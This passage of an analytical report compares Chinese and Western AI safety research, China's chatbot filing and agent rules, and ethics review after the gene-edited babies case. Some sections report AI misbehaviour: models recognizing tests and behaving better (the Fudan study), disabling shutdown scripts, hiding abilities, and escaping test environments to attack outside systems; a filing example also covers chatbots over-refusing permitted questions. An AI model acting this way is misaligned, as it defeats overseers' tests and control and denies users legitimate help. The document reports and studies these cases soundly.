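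The pressure to publish continued after official bonuses ended. *Research Misconduct in China* (Zhang and Wang, 2024), a study of three elite universities based on interviews and internal documents, traces this pressure to a national programme for building world-class universities. Each layer of administration added to the demands from above, so individual researchers faced the harshest ones, and some felt they had to break the rules of honest research to keep their careers. The study was not about AI safety, and three universities are too few to show how common misconduct is, but it does show how a promotion system can lead people to act in ways they know are wrong.

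In AI safety, pressure to publish is more likely to bias researchers towards work that is easy to publish than to lead to fraud. Researchers can test ten models on a new set of harmful questions and have a table of scores within months, while trying to work out whether a model has hidden goals may take years and produce nothing. A young lecturer approaching a promotion review has good reason to choose the first kind of project, whatever he or she believes about the risks of AI. American lecturers face similar reviews, so this bias alone does not explain a difference between the countries, but it matters more in China because a larger share of the field works in universities there.

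### Donors and company teams in the West

Western AI safety research mostly developed outside universities. Labenz describes a few unusual people persuading one rich patron to support them, then spending a decade on an unpopular idea. A Western graduate can still leave college, join a small nonprofit and work on a question that neither the government nor a leading company considers important. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and predicts well over $1 billion in 2027 if companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Part of that money would come from fortunes made at the companies the nonprofits examine, which would create its own pressure on the nonprofits.

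Western researchers can also work on safety inside AI companies. A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can study a model before its release and has colleagues who can change it. A professor in China or the United States usually gets only the finished model, often through the same paid service as any other customer.

Chinese law makes donor funding for AI safety research hard to copy. The Charity Law of 2016 places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese nonprofits went from receiving 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to receiving that share from domestic sources, according to research by Shawn Shieh cited by ChinaTalk. Companies supplied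 77 percent of Chinese donations in 2023, while individuals supplied 67 percent of American ones. Corporate donors favour uncontroversial causes, and health and education together received 62 percent of the Chinese money. Although China has 539 billionaires, a wealthy individual is less likely to fund work on an unusual concern in this system.

In China, the state and the universities have taken over part of the work of building the AI safety field. Labenz thinks AI safety entered Chinese universities faster than American ones, and he credits China for this. The disadvantage of the university route is that a beginner needs a supervisor who already wants to work on the subject. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which plans to send students abroad and host foreign residents. Speakers said they hoped to match Constellation in Berkeley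 and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centres where safety researchers work side by side. In their slides, they credited earlier work by METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The organisers had no objection in principle to the Western way of building a field, and they were reproducing what they could of it inside a university.

### Models that recognize a test

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai noticed during routine tests that a model sometimes wrote, in its reasoning before answering, that it was probably being tested, and then behaved more safely. This problem affects every safety evaluation. For *Evaluation Faking* (2025), the researchers ran a range of models through standard safety tests, searched the written reasoning for signs that a model had recognized the test, and compared its safety scores with and without those signs.

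In the May 2025 version, models trained to reason step by step recognized tests 16 percent more often than models without such training. The tendency to behave better under test rose by more than 30 percent in some cases between models of 32 billion and 671 billion parameters, and was negligible in smaller models. With a simple memory of earlier exchanges, a system was 2.3 times as likely to recognize a test, and its safety score was 19 percent higher.

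If these results hold, a good safety score becomes less informative as models improve, because some of the score may reflect their recognition of the test. The main weakness is that the measurement relies on written reasoning, which is an imperfect record of what determines a model's answer. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, or mention a test without changing its behavior. Large models also differ from small ones in many ways besides their ability to recognize a test.

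Labenz pairs the Fudan paper with work at Anthropic on the same problem, and he found close Western counterparts for most of the Chinese papers he examined. Some of this similarity is probably imitation, which the promotion system would encourage, since topics that Western conferences already accept are safer to pursue. Western researchers also draw on Chinese work. Colville (2026), in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, describes a team from Berkeley and Google DeepMind that used Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to study how to detect when a model is withholding what it knows. The team chose these models because they already withhold information on censored political topics, so they didn't have to be trained to lie for the experiment.

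### The 45-degree line

Shanghai AI Laboratory produced about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that the laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical advances, and that safety is not its stated focus. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, nevertheless coined the best-known slogan in Chinese AI safety.

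Zhou presented the "45-degree line" in a 2024 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He argued that safety should rise at the same rate as capability, which gives a line with a slope of one on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Suppose that a lab's newest model scores 80 on a capability test, up from 40 for the previous model, and 50 on a safety test, also up from 40. Safety has risen 10 points and capability 40, a slope of one quarter, so the lab has fallen well below the line. Labenz found little dispute in China that Chinese models are below it today.

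Safety and capability have no common unit, so the geometry is less exact than it looks. If the lab rescored its safety test so that the same improvement counted for 40 points, it would be back on the line without making anything safer. The slogan also leaves open whether a lab below the line should slow its work on capability or maintain that work and hire more safety researchers.

In the paper that sets out the idea, Zhou and his colleagues arrange safety methods in three layers. The lowest consists of basic training that makes a model roughly follow human intentions. Methods in the middle layer let people inspect and correct a system, and in the top layer a system examines its own conduct and its understanding of human values. Logogram questions the ordering. The paper places "unlearning", which trains a model to lose unwanted knowledge or behavior, in the lowest layer and training on human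 feedback in the middle one, though the two work in similar ways. Other entries, such as reading a large model's internal mechanisms, are goals nobody has reached yet. The laboratory built a model called SafeWork-R1 to show that safety can be part of development from the start, but Logogram could not clearly distinguish its training process from the usual one.

The laboratory's risk assessments are more concrete. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, unsupervised AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, the laboratory considered where someone might use a model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. It then tested recent models for those abilities and set two thresholds. A model below the "yellow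 line" is fit for routine use with monitoring. If a model crosses that line, developers should strengthen the safeguards and restrict access. If it crosses the "red line", they should suspend its development or release.

None of the models crossed a red line. None reached even the yellow line for hacking or unsupervised AI research, and only some reasoning models reached it for deception and self-replication. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said that a firmer answer would need a closer study of how an attack might happen.

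Western critics often say that Chinese institutions do not do this kind of work. The red line also gives an instruction, which the 45-degree slogan does not. But the laboratory chose its own thresholds and cannot make a company stop. The findings are also dated, since Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on Concordia's own monitor had risen severalfold. Zhou may have more influence through the national standards group that he chairs. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If the group wrote thresholds like these into a standard that regulators enforced, companies that do not share his norm would have an incentive to follow it.

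### What senior scientists say

In 2023 Huang Tiejun signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In 2025 he argued that the answer to more powerful AI was stronger defences, and that nobody should weaken the AI itself. A short pause doesn't strictly contradict this, though the emphasis is different. He expects machines to match people at everything by about 2045. He has also called for investment in managing the risks to match the enthusiasm for development, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the research institute he chairs, has produced little safety research.

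Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found AI research in China, has worried more about the weaknesses of present systems than about future superintelligence. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost control of rudimentary ones. He was referring to neural networks that behave unpredictably and are easy to fool. At the time he dismissed the danger of someone using AI to make weapons and considered deepfake fraud more pressing. Zhang also sees a built-in conflict between intelligence and control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

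Public statements by prominent Chinese scientists need careful reading, since few would openly contradict the Party. Logogram argues that these statements are still informative where the leadership has not settled on a position. Most of the remarks it collected were in Chinese and addressed to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to reassure foreigners. Logogram chose the three men, Huang, Zhou and Zhang, partly because they speak about safety more than most of their colleagues.

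Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risks from advanced AI are. Colville reports that Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, said in December 2025 that AI would not match humans for at least another 20 years. A month later Zeng Yi, another Beijing researcher, told the *People's Daily* that current safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

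### Surveys and interviews

The best-known comparison of Chinese and American researchers dates from 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They received replies from 352 people, 21 percent of those they contacted, and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents with first degrees from China gave this an even chance of happening within 28 years, while those with American first degrees gave it an even chance within 76 years.

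The result is the opposite of the current stereotype that Americans expect superintelligence soon and the Chinese consider it remote. But it is weak evidence about Chinese research culture. The researchers grouped people by where they had studied, and many Chinese graduates who publish at such conferences work in America. The question was also about timing, and a person can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it. Opinion on timing has changed greatly in both countries since 2016.

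A recent interview study found a sharp division within the United States between AI researchers in companies and those in universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of leading American AI companies and nine academics. They asked about AI that could do AI research and so speed up its own development, which 20 of the 25 named among the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers took the prospect of very rapid self-improvement more seriously than academics did, and discussed it regularly at work with their managers' encouragement. One interviewee said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being taken for a crackpot, and another said that academics feared losing funding.

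Company researchers see new models early, which may give them better evidence. But their employers profit when investors expect astonishing progress, and people who already believe in such progress are more likely to join these firms. The study's results cannot show which effect is stronger. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them through recommendations or professional contacts. A single author devised the categories for the answers.

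Labenz asked a professor in China who had published widely on AI safety whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. Many American professors might have given the same answer, though a visitor from Berkeley could easily take it for a national difference. Comparing Chinese professors with Anthropic staff confuses the effect of country with that of workplace.

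Field and colleagues offer only a few second-hand remarks about China. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, did not believe in an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. Research on company staff also focuses heavily on the United States. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies based on interviews, surveys and similar methods. Of these, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia. This evidence is too thin to show whether Chinese AI researchers worry less about losing control of AI than Americans in similar jobs, or just as much.

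## The 2023 hold on chatbot launches and the filing system that followed

A Chinese company cannot legally release a chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has accepted its filing, regardless of what the company's researchers think about the dangers of AI. The system dates from 2023, when companies held back their ChatGPT competitors for months while officials wrote the rules.

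### The hold

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Baidu, the Chinese search company, followed in March 2023 with Ernie Bot, open only to invited users, and in April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. The rules required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* as effectively impossible.

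Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggestions for softening the draft, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August. They required developers to take effective measures to improve their training data, a much easier standard than the draft's, and exempted models that a company or university does not offer to the public. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months after the invitation-only launch, and several rivals opened their chatbots the same day.

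Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, says that companies held up releases for three to six months and that the first approvals were "essentially licenses". The hold applied to launches, so companies could keep training stronger models while they waited. Chinese companies therefore lost users and revenue, but probably much less technical progress.

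American companies, like Chinese ones, held back chatbots in 2023 because regulators could keep them out of a market. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the European Union until July after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks when the Italian regulator intervened. European officials were worried about privacy, while the CAC was mainly worried about content.

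Singer and Sheehan attribute the softening to officials' recent discovery that Chinese AI lagged behind American AI and to the weak economy, with youth unemployment at 21.3 percent in June 2023. Their wider theory is that China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The strict April draft doesn't fit this theory well, because the CAC wrote it after the shock of ChatGPT, although Singer and Sheehan reply that regulators at first followed an established routine. Under their theory, the success of DeepSeek's R1 should have made the state stricter again, although the weak economy favors looser control.

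### From licence to registration

In Chinese administrative law, filing (*bei'an*) means putting something on record with an authority, which is formally weaker than asking for permission. In 2023 the distinction hardly mattered, because a company could not launch a chatbot until the CAC had put the service on record. By the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 filed services, 64 from 2023 and 238 from 2024. Provincial offices had also begun using a lighter procedure for apps built on a model that someone else had already filed, and they registered 105 of these apps in 2024.

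Sheehan now considers the process closer to registration than licensing. Officials rarely refuse a filing outright, but a company still spends many staff hours running the tests and submitting the results. Far more companies had chatbots to file in 2024, so the higher count does not prove that officials became more lenient.

### How a company files

The filing requirement applies to services that are available to the public in mainland China and have what the Interim Measures call "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". This includes nearly any general chatbot, even one from a small company, but excludes models that a lab uses only internally, no matter how powerful they are.

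The company first tests its own service and writes a safety assessment. It sends the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office checks the file and passes it to the national CAC, which reviews the service again before adding it to the public list. According to Sheehan, officials ask for accounts and technical access so they can put their own questions to the model, and have not historically asked for its weights.

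A technical standard specifies what companies must test. According to the China Media Project, the version in force since 1 November 2025 covers 31 risks and requires companies to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates. The pass marks below come from the February 2024 technical document on which the standard builds.

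Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch a Chinese-language chatbot and gets these results.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Start-up's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 3,890 acceptable (97.3%) | Pass |
| Answers to questions from the test bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 938 acceptable (93.8%) | Pass |
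| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 refused (7%) | Fail |

The start-up fails because its chatbot refuses too many permitted questions. The last check includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, which a nervous developer might block. To pass, the start-up has to cut refusals on this check from 21 to 15. It can make only three more mistakes on the questions the chatbot should refuse, since a score below 285 would fail that check. It has to train a model to tell a permitted question about a sensitive subject from a forbidden one, which is much harder than blocking a list of words.

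### What the tests reward

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct, seven concern the rights of individuals, and two concern accuracy and reliability in sensitive uses. The 2024 document requires at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. Political and discriminatory content therefore accounts for 850 of the 1,130 prescribed questions, or about three quarters. The company can choose how to distribute the remaining 870 questions in its bank.

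A set of sample questions, partly written by one of the bodies that drafted the standard, illustrates the political part. Colville found questions that test whether a model recognizes human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, and whether it treats the democratization of Taiwan as "undermining national unity". When asked about Taiwan's democratization, a Zhipu model replied that it had not taken place. Sheehan estimates that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political content and social issues.

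This work makes a lab good at filtering training data, training classifiers, steering a model away from a topic without making it useless, and updating its defences every month. Some of these skills also apply to other dangers. A lab that can stop a chatbot from discussing a banned protest can, if someone decides it should, use the same methods to stop the chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

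The methods work poorly for dangers that do not show up in a single answer. A bank of questions would not reveal, for example, whether an agent with access to a computer will try to break out of its test environment. A pass mark of 90 percent also makes sense for thousands of mildly objectionable sentences but not for weapons, where one good recipe among 1,000 answers could be a disaster. If Chinese labs treat safety as compliance, as visitors to DeepSeek's peers reported, the filing tests strongly influence which kinds of safety they know how to provide.

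### Agents and loss of control

Officials have since become concerned with what AI systems do as well as what they write. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. That spring the open-source agent OpenClaw alarmed the cybersecurity authorities. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that a national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw in the two weeks to 28 April.

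On 8 May the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls for developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, according to a Reuters report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a lawyers' guide to the policy, gives examples of how agents can go wrong. In one, a customer-service agent that should only look up orders issues refunds because someone gave it too many permissions, a much more ordinary failure than an AI system permanently escaping human control.

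The officials behind the policy worry about agents misbehaving, but they also want agents to be widely used. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official links the policy to the government's target of more than 70 percent adoption for agents and similar products by 2027. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered approach, with mandatory standards, filing and product recalls for sectors such as healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation where the risk is low.

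The official list of dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework has grown quickly. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual with more than 30 measures for developers, operators and users.

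TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows signs of improving itself and that its speed and direction may exceed what humans can predict and control. A box on unexpected behavior, based on industry reports, describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that recognized a test and hid their abilities, and models that broke out of isolation to raise their test scores and then attacked real systems outside. The last case resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Two weeks before the framework appeared, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against models that do this.

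TC260 describes these dangers in much the same terms as Western safety researchers do. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, notes that the framework covers much else, including illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also counts foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

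The framework's agent appendix is more practical. It calls for organisations to give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, to have a person approve risky operations, and to cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. Its stated first priority is nevertheless to promote innovation, and it leaves rules on catastrophic risks to further study.

### Which rules bind

Many of these documents have no legal force of their own. Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory, those marked GB/T are recommended, and those marked GB/Z are guidance documents.

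| Document | Status in October 2026 | What follows for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI, August 2023 | Binding | Safety assessment and filing before a public launch |
| Technical standard for generative AI services, November 2025 | Recommended (GB/T), but reviewers use it | Hard to avoid for anyone who files |
| Rules on labelling AI-generated content, September 2025 | Binding | Visible and hidden labels |
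| Regulation on AI companions, July 2026 | Binding | Safety assessment; no virtual partners for minors |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | Policy document | Shows what officials will regulate next |
| Seven standards on communication between agents, May 2026 | Guidance (GB/Z) | Optional for now |
| Safety standard for agent applications | Mandatory once finished; in drafting | Nothing yet |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Nothing enforceable |

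The technical standard is formally a recommendation, but it is binding in practice because a company that ignores it risks having its filing sent back. The framework is not enforced this way, so a company that neglects the box on deceptive models can still file and launch its chatbot.

Guidance can become law over time. The market regulator plans to make the standards on agents' identity codes mandatory when the time is right, according to a Hong Kong report, etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026). But drafts tend to get weaker before they are final. The draft regulation on AI companions required a person to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Its rules on children are stricter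 than the draft's. As in 2023, officials listened to industry about what it could manage.

The planned standard for agents is the most likely way for concern about loss of control to become an enforceable duty. China's standards authority approved it for drafting in July 2026, according to the Xinhua report *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), which calls it the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. The drafters are supposed to turn general red lines into requirements that a laboratory can test. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company with its own AI products, leads the drafting with two technical institutes.

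The standard will cover products and services offered to the public. If the final version keeps that scope, it will exclude some of the incidents that worry TC260 most, because models that break out of a test environment do so before launch. The filing rules don't cover these incidents either.

A general AI law would be the obvious way to close this gap. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have each drafted one, the latest at Nanjing University in April 2026, but two articles in state media that month argued it was too early for such a law. The revised Cybersecurity Law now includes a clause on AI, and separate rules cover ethics review of research projects.

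### What Western law requires

Western laws on frontier AI focus on different harms than China's filing system does, and they apply at a different stage. No statute in the table below requires a developer to get official approval before a release.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, report serious incidents |
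| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a frontier safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours |

The European rules presume that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They also apply to Chinese companies that offer such a model in the EU. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. California's strictest duties begin at 10²⁶ operations and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small lab with a powerful model can be exempt from them. One Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy,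 and another, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

California's law requires a company to publish a plan explaining how it assesses the risk of a catastrophe, meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company sets its own thresholds and tests, and the state penalises it for failing to publish the plan or follow it. In China, a company's chatbot must meet fixed pass marks and an official can question it, but the company can pass without testing for catastrophic risks. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the Chinese filing system does not cover.

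SB 53 gives Californian officials no power to delay a model, even if they read an alarming safety report about it. The CAC has that power but has not asked for such reports.

Models capable of serious cyberattacks have recently changed the American government's behavior faster than any law did, and without a settled procedure. President Trump had come to office promising to leave the AI industry alone. In ChinaTalk's interview, the host Jordan Schneider says that Trump took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline, and he quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who calls the present situation a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models. Sheehan describes months in which nobody seemed to know which agency was in charge.

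### Restraint or information control

The optimistic view of the Chinese system starts from the 2023 hold, when the state made an ambitious industry wait, in the middle of a race, until it was satisfied with the rules. The hold counts against the claim that China could never slow down for safety, although the state had other reasons for it. China now has a department that receives test results before every public launch, staff with years of practice, and companies used to complying. Sheehan thinks this infrastructure would let China respond to models with dangerous hacking abilities about as smoothly as any country could. He expects the CAC to add cyber tests to its existing ones, and to give access to a dangerous model first to the government and operators of critical infrastructure, then to companies, and then to the public.

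Critics start from those reasons. Colville argues that the system protects the Party first, and that calling this "safety" disguises it. He also points out that some Western definitions of catastrophic AI risk include helping authoritarian governments manipulate what people know. On that view, a chatbot that passes the filing tests is part of the danger. Critics can also argue that the state gave up little in 2023, because Chinese models were behind, the delay applied to launches, and officials softened the rules after companies and scholars objected. Holding back a world-leading model when the economy needs growth would be a much harder decision.

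The critics describe what the system has done so far more accurately, since the standard and the hours spent on it are mostly about content. The claim about capacity could still be right, because an office built for censorship can also stop a launch for another reason. The filing tests Sheehan describes do not yet cover cyberattacks. But during a recent CAC campaign against problems in AI apps, MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code, a danger Western labs also test for.

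## Ethics review in China, from the gene-edited babies to AI projects

Filing applies to AI services about to reach the public, while a separate Chinese system of ethics review is meant to examine research before it begins. Much of that system grew out of a scandal in biology. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. Critics blamed the ambitions and habits of Chinese science as well as the scientist himself, much as others now attribute the conduct of AI labs to the country they are in.

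### The experiment and its forged approval

He Jiankui recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. His team used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to disable CCR5 in the couples' embryos. CCR5 is the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists treat editing embryos far more cautiously than editing an adult's cells because changes to an embryo can pass to later generations.

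The medical case for editing the embryos was weak, because washing the father's sperm before fertilisation already prevents infection, and the team did that too. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) points out that neither twin ended up with the natural protective mutation, and that the editing made unplanned changes elsewhere in their DNA. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research.

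Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had forged the ethics review papers. He had also sent other people to take the couples' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing, according to court findings reported by Sixth Tone.

Accounts of the approval still conflict. In 2018 the head of the ethics panel at a private Shenzhen hospital told the Associated Press that the project was ethical. The hospital then said that the signatures on the form looked forged and that its panel had never met to discuss the project. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, published five years later, still refers to "the hospital that approved" the research. Depending on which account is right, either nobody checked forged papers or the reviewers approved a project they should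 have rejected. The court accepted that the papers were forged, but it heard the case in private, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence.

In December 2019 the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan ($430,000), according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). He pleaded guilty. One colleague received two years and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. The judgment also revealed that a third edited child had been born.

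### Who knew and who objected

A publicist hired by He Jiankui later listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing, according to Cohen (2019) in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’*. RNZ (2019) reported that they included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. In *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, Choi and Marchione (2019) established from Craig Mello's emails that the American Nobel laureate learned of the pregnancy and objected to the experiment, but stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's biotech company.

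Nobody in this circle told the public or the wider scientific community. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, noted that some later defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. Chen and colleagues add that a scientist who spoke up risked a reputation as a troublemaker, and that there was no obvious body to which to report research abroad.

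Scientists in China objected quickly after the news broke, and 122 of them signed a statement calling the affair "extremely unfair" to the many honest scholars in their field (quoted in *The trust game*, Braun and Meacham, 2019). The official *People's Daily Online* at first celebrated "a historical breakthrough", then deleted its article when condemnation spread.

### Did Chinese research culture cause it?

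The case against Chinese research culture starts with the state's economic ambitions. Chen and colleagues write that the state had made biomedicine a strategic industry and judged universities partly on how much of their research they turned into economic growth. He Jiankui did well under this system. The government chose him for its main talent programme, state television praised his gene-sequencing machine, and he became an owner or major shareholder of at least seven companies.

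Guidelines from 2003 plainly ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo, but they had no legal force. Hospitals and universities had review boards, but some existed mainly for show, and many researchers regarded review boards as a Western import. It seems, then, that He Jiankui could expect fame if he succeeded and little punishment if he broke the rules. The first response of *People's Daily Online* is good evidence that he had reason to expect praise at home.

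Each premise is partly true, but none applies only to China. He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube and presented his work at an international summit, so he also wanted foreign recognition. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* lists competitive nationalism, prestige for "firsts" and inadequate review among the causes, and finds them in modified forms around the world. The United States has no outright ban on editing embryos for pregnancy, but Congress stops the drug regulator from considering applications for trials. American review boards also developed after scandals, including the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis, so China's habit of strengthening oversight only after a disaster is not unusual.

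The forged ethics approval can support either side. A scientist with nothing to fear from ethics review would not have needed to forge an approval, but nobody detected the forgery until journalists exposed the project. Thousands of Chinese biologists had the same ambitions and worked under the same weak rules, and only one is known to have run such an experiment. These conditions may have made the experiment more likely in China than elsewhere, though one case is not enough to estimate by how much.

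Incentives explain more than norms do. Weeks before starting his gene-editing project, He Jiankui wrote that editing embryos for pregnancy without resolving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible." He knew the norm, and his Chinese colleagues shared it, but the reward for ignoring it was large and the penalty uncertain.

### From a national committee to general rules

Chinese ethicists pressed for changes to those incentives. In May 2019 several of them published "Reboot ethics governance in China" in *Nature*, with proposals that included regulation, registration and monitoring, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In July the leadership approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee. The court had to convict He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, since no law dealt specifically with what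 he had done. In 2020 the legislature made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

In October 2023, the science ministry and nine other bodies issued general rules for research. The rules, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), require an ethics committee to have at least seven members, including people from outside the organisation and people trained in ethics or law. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a project. Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. One is basic research on altering the genes of human embryos, and three others cover AI or systems that combine people and machines.

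### The AI measures of April 2026

On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, issued separate measures for AI. AI Safety in China reports that the draft had required organisations to set up AI ethics committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text drops that phrase.

In Geopolitechs's translation, the measures follow the 2023 rules, which require an ethics committee where an organisation's AI research "involves sensitive S&T ethics areas". In its commentary, Geopolitechs interprets the duty more broadly, as covering every university, institute and company developing AI. Neither the measures nor the 2023 rules define "sensitive", so a company has some room to decide that the duty doesn't apply to it. An organisation without a suitable committee must send projects that need review to an outside service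 centre.

The leader of a project that may pose ethical risks has to submit a plan describing the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected users. The submission must also include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee considers fairness, privacy, transparency and whether people can control the system and intervene in it. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. It must check approved projects at least once a year and can suspend them.

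Three kinds of project need expert re-examination after the committee has approved them:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

A provincial authority or a ministry organises this second review, which must include at least five experts under the 2023 rules. Committees must check these projects every six months. The second review can be skipped if the project is already subject to filing or a similar procedure that covers ethics. A company preparing a public chatbot may therefore need approval only from its own committee before it files.

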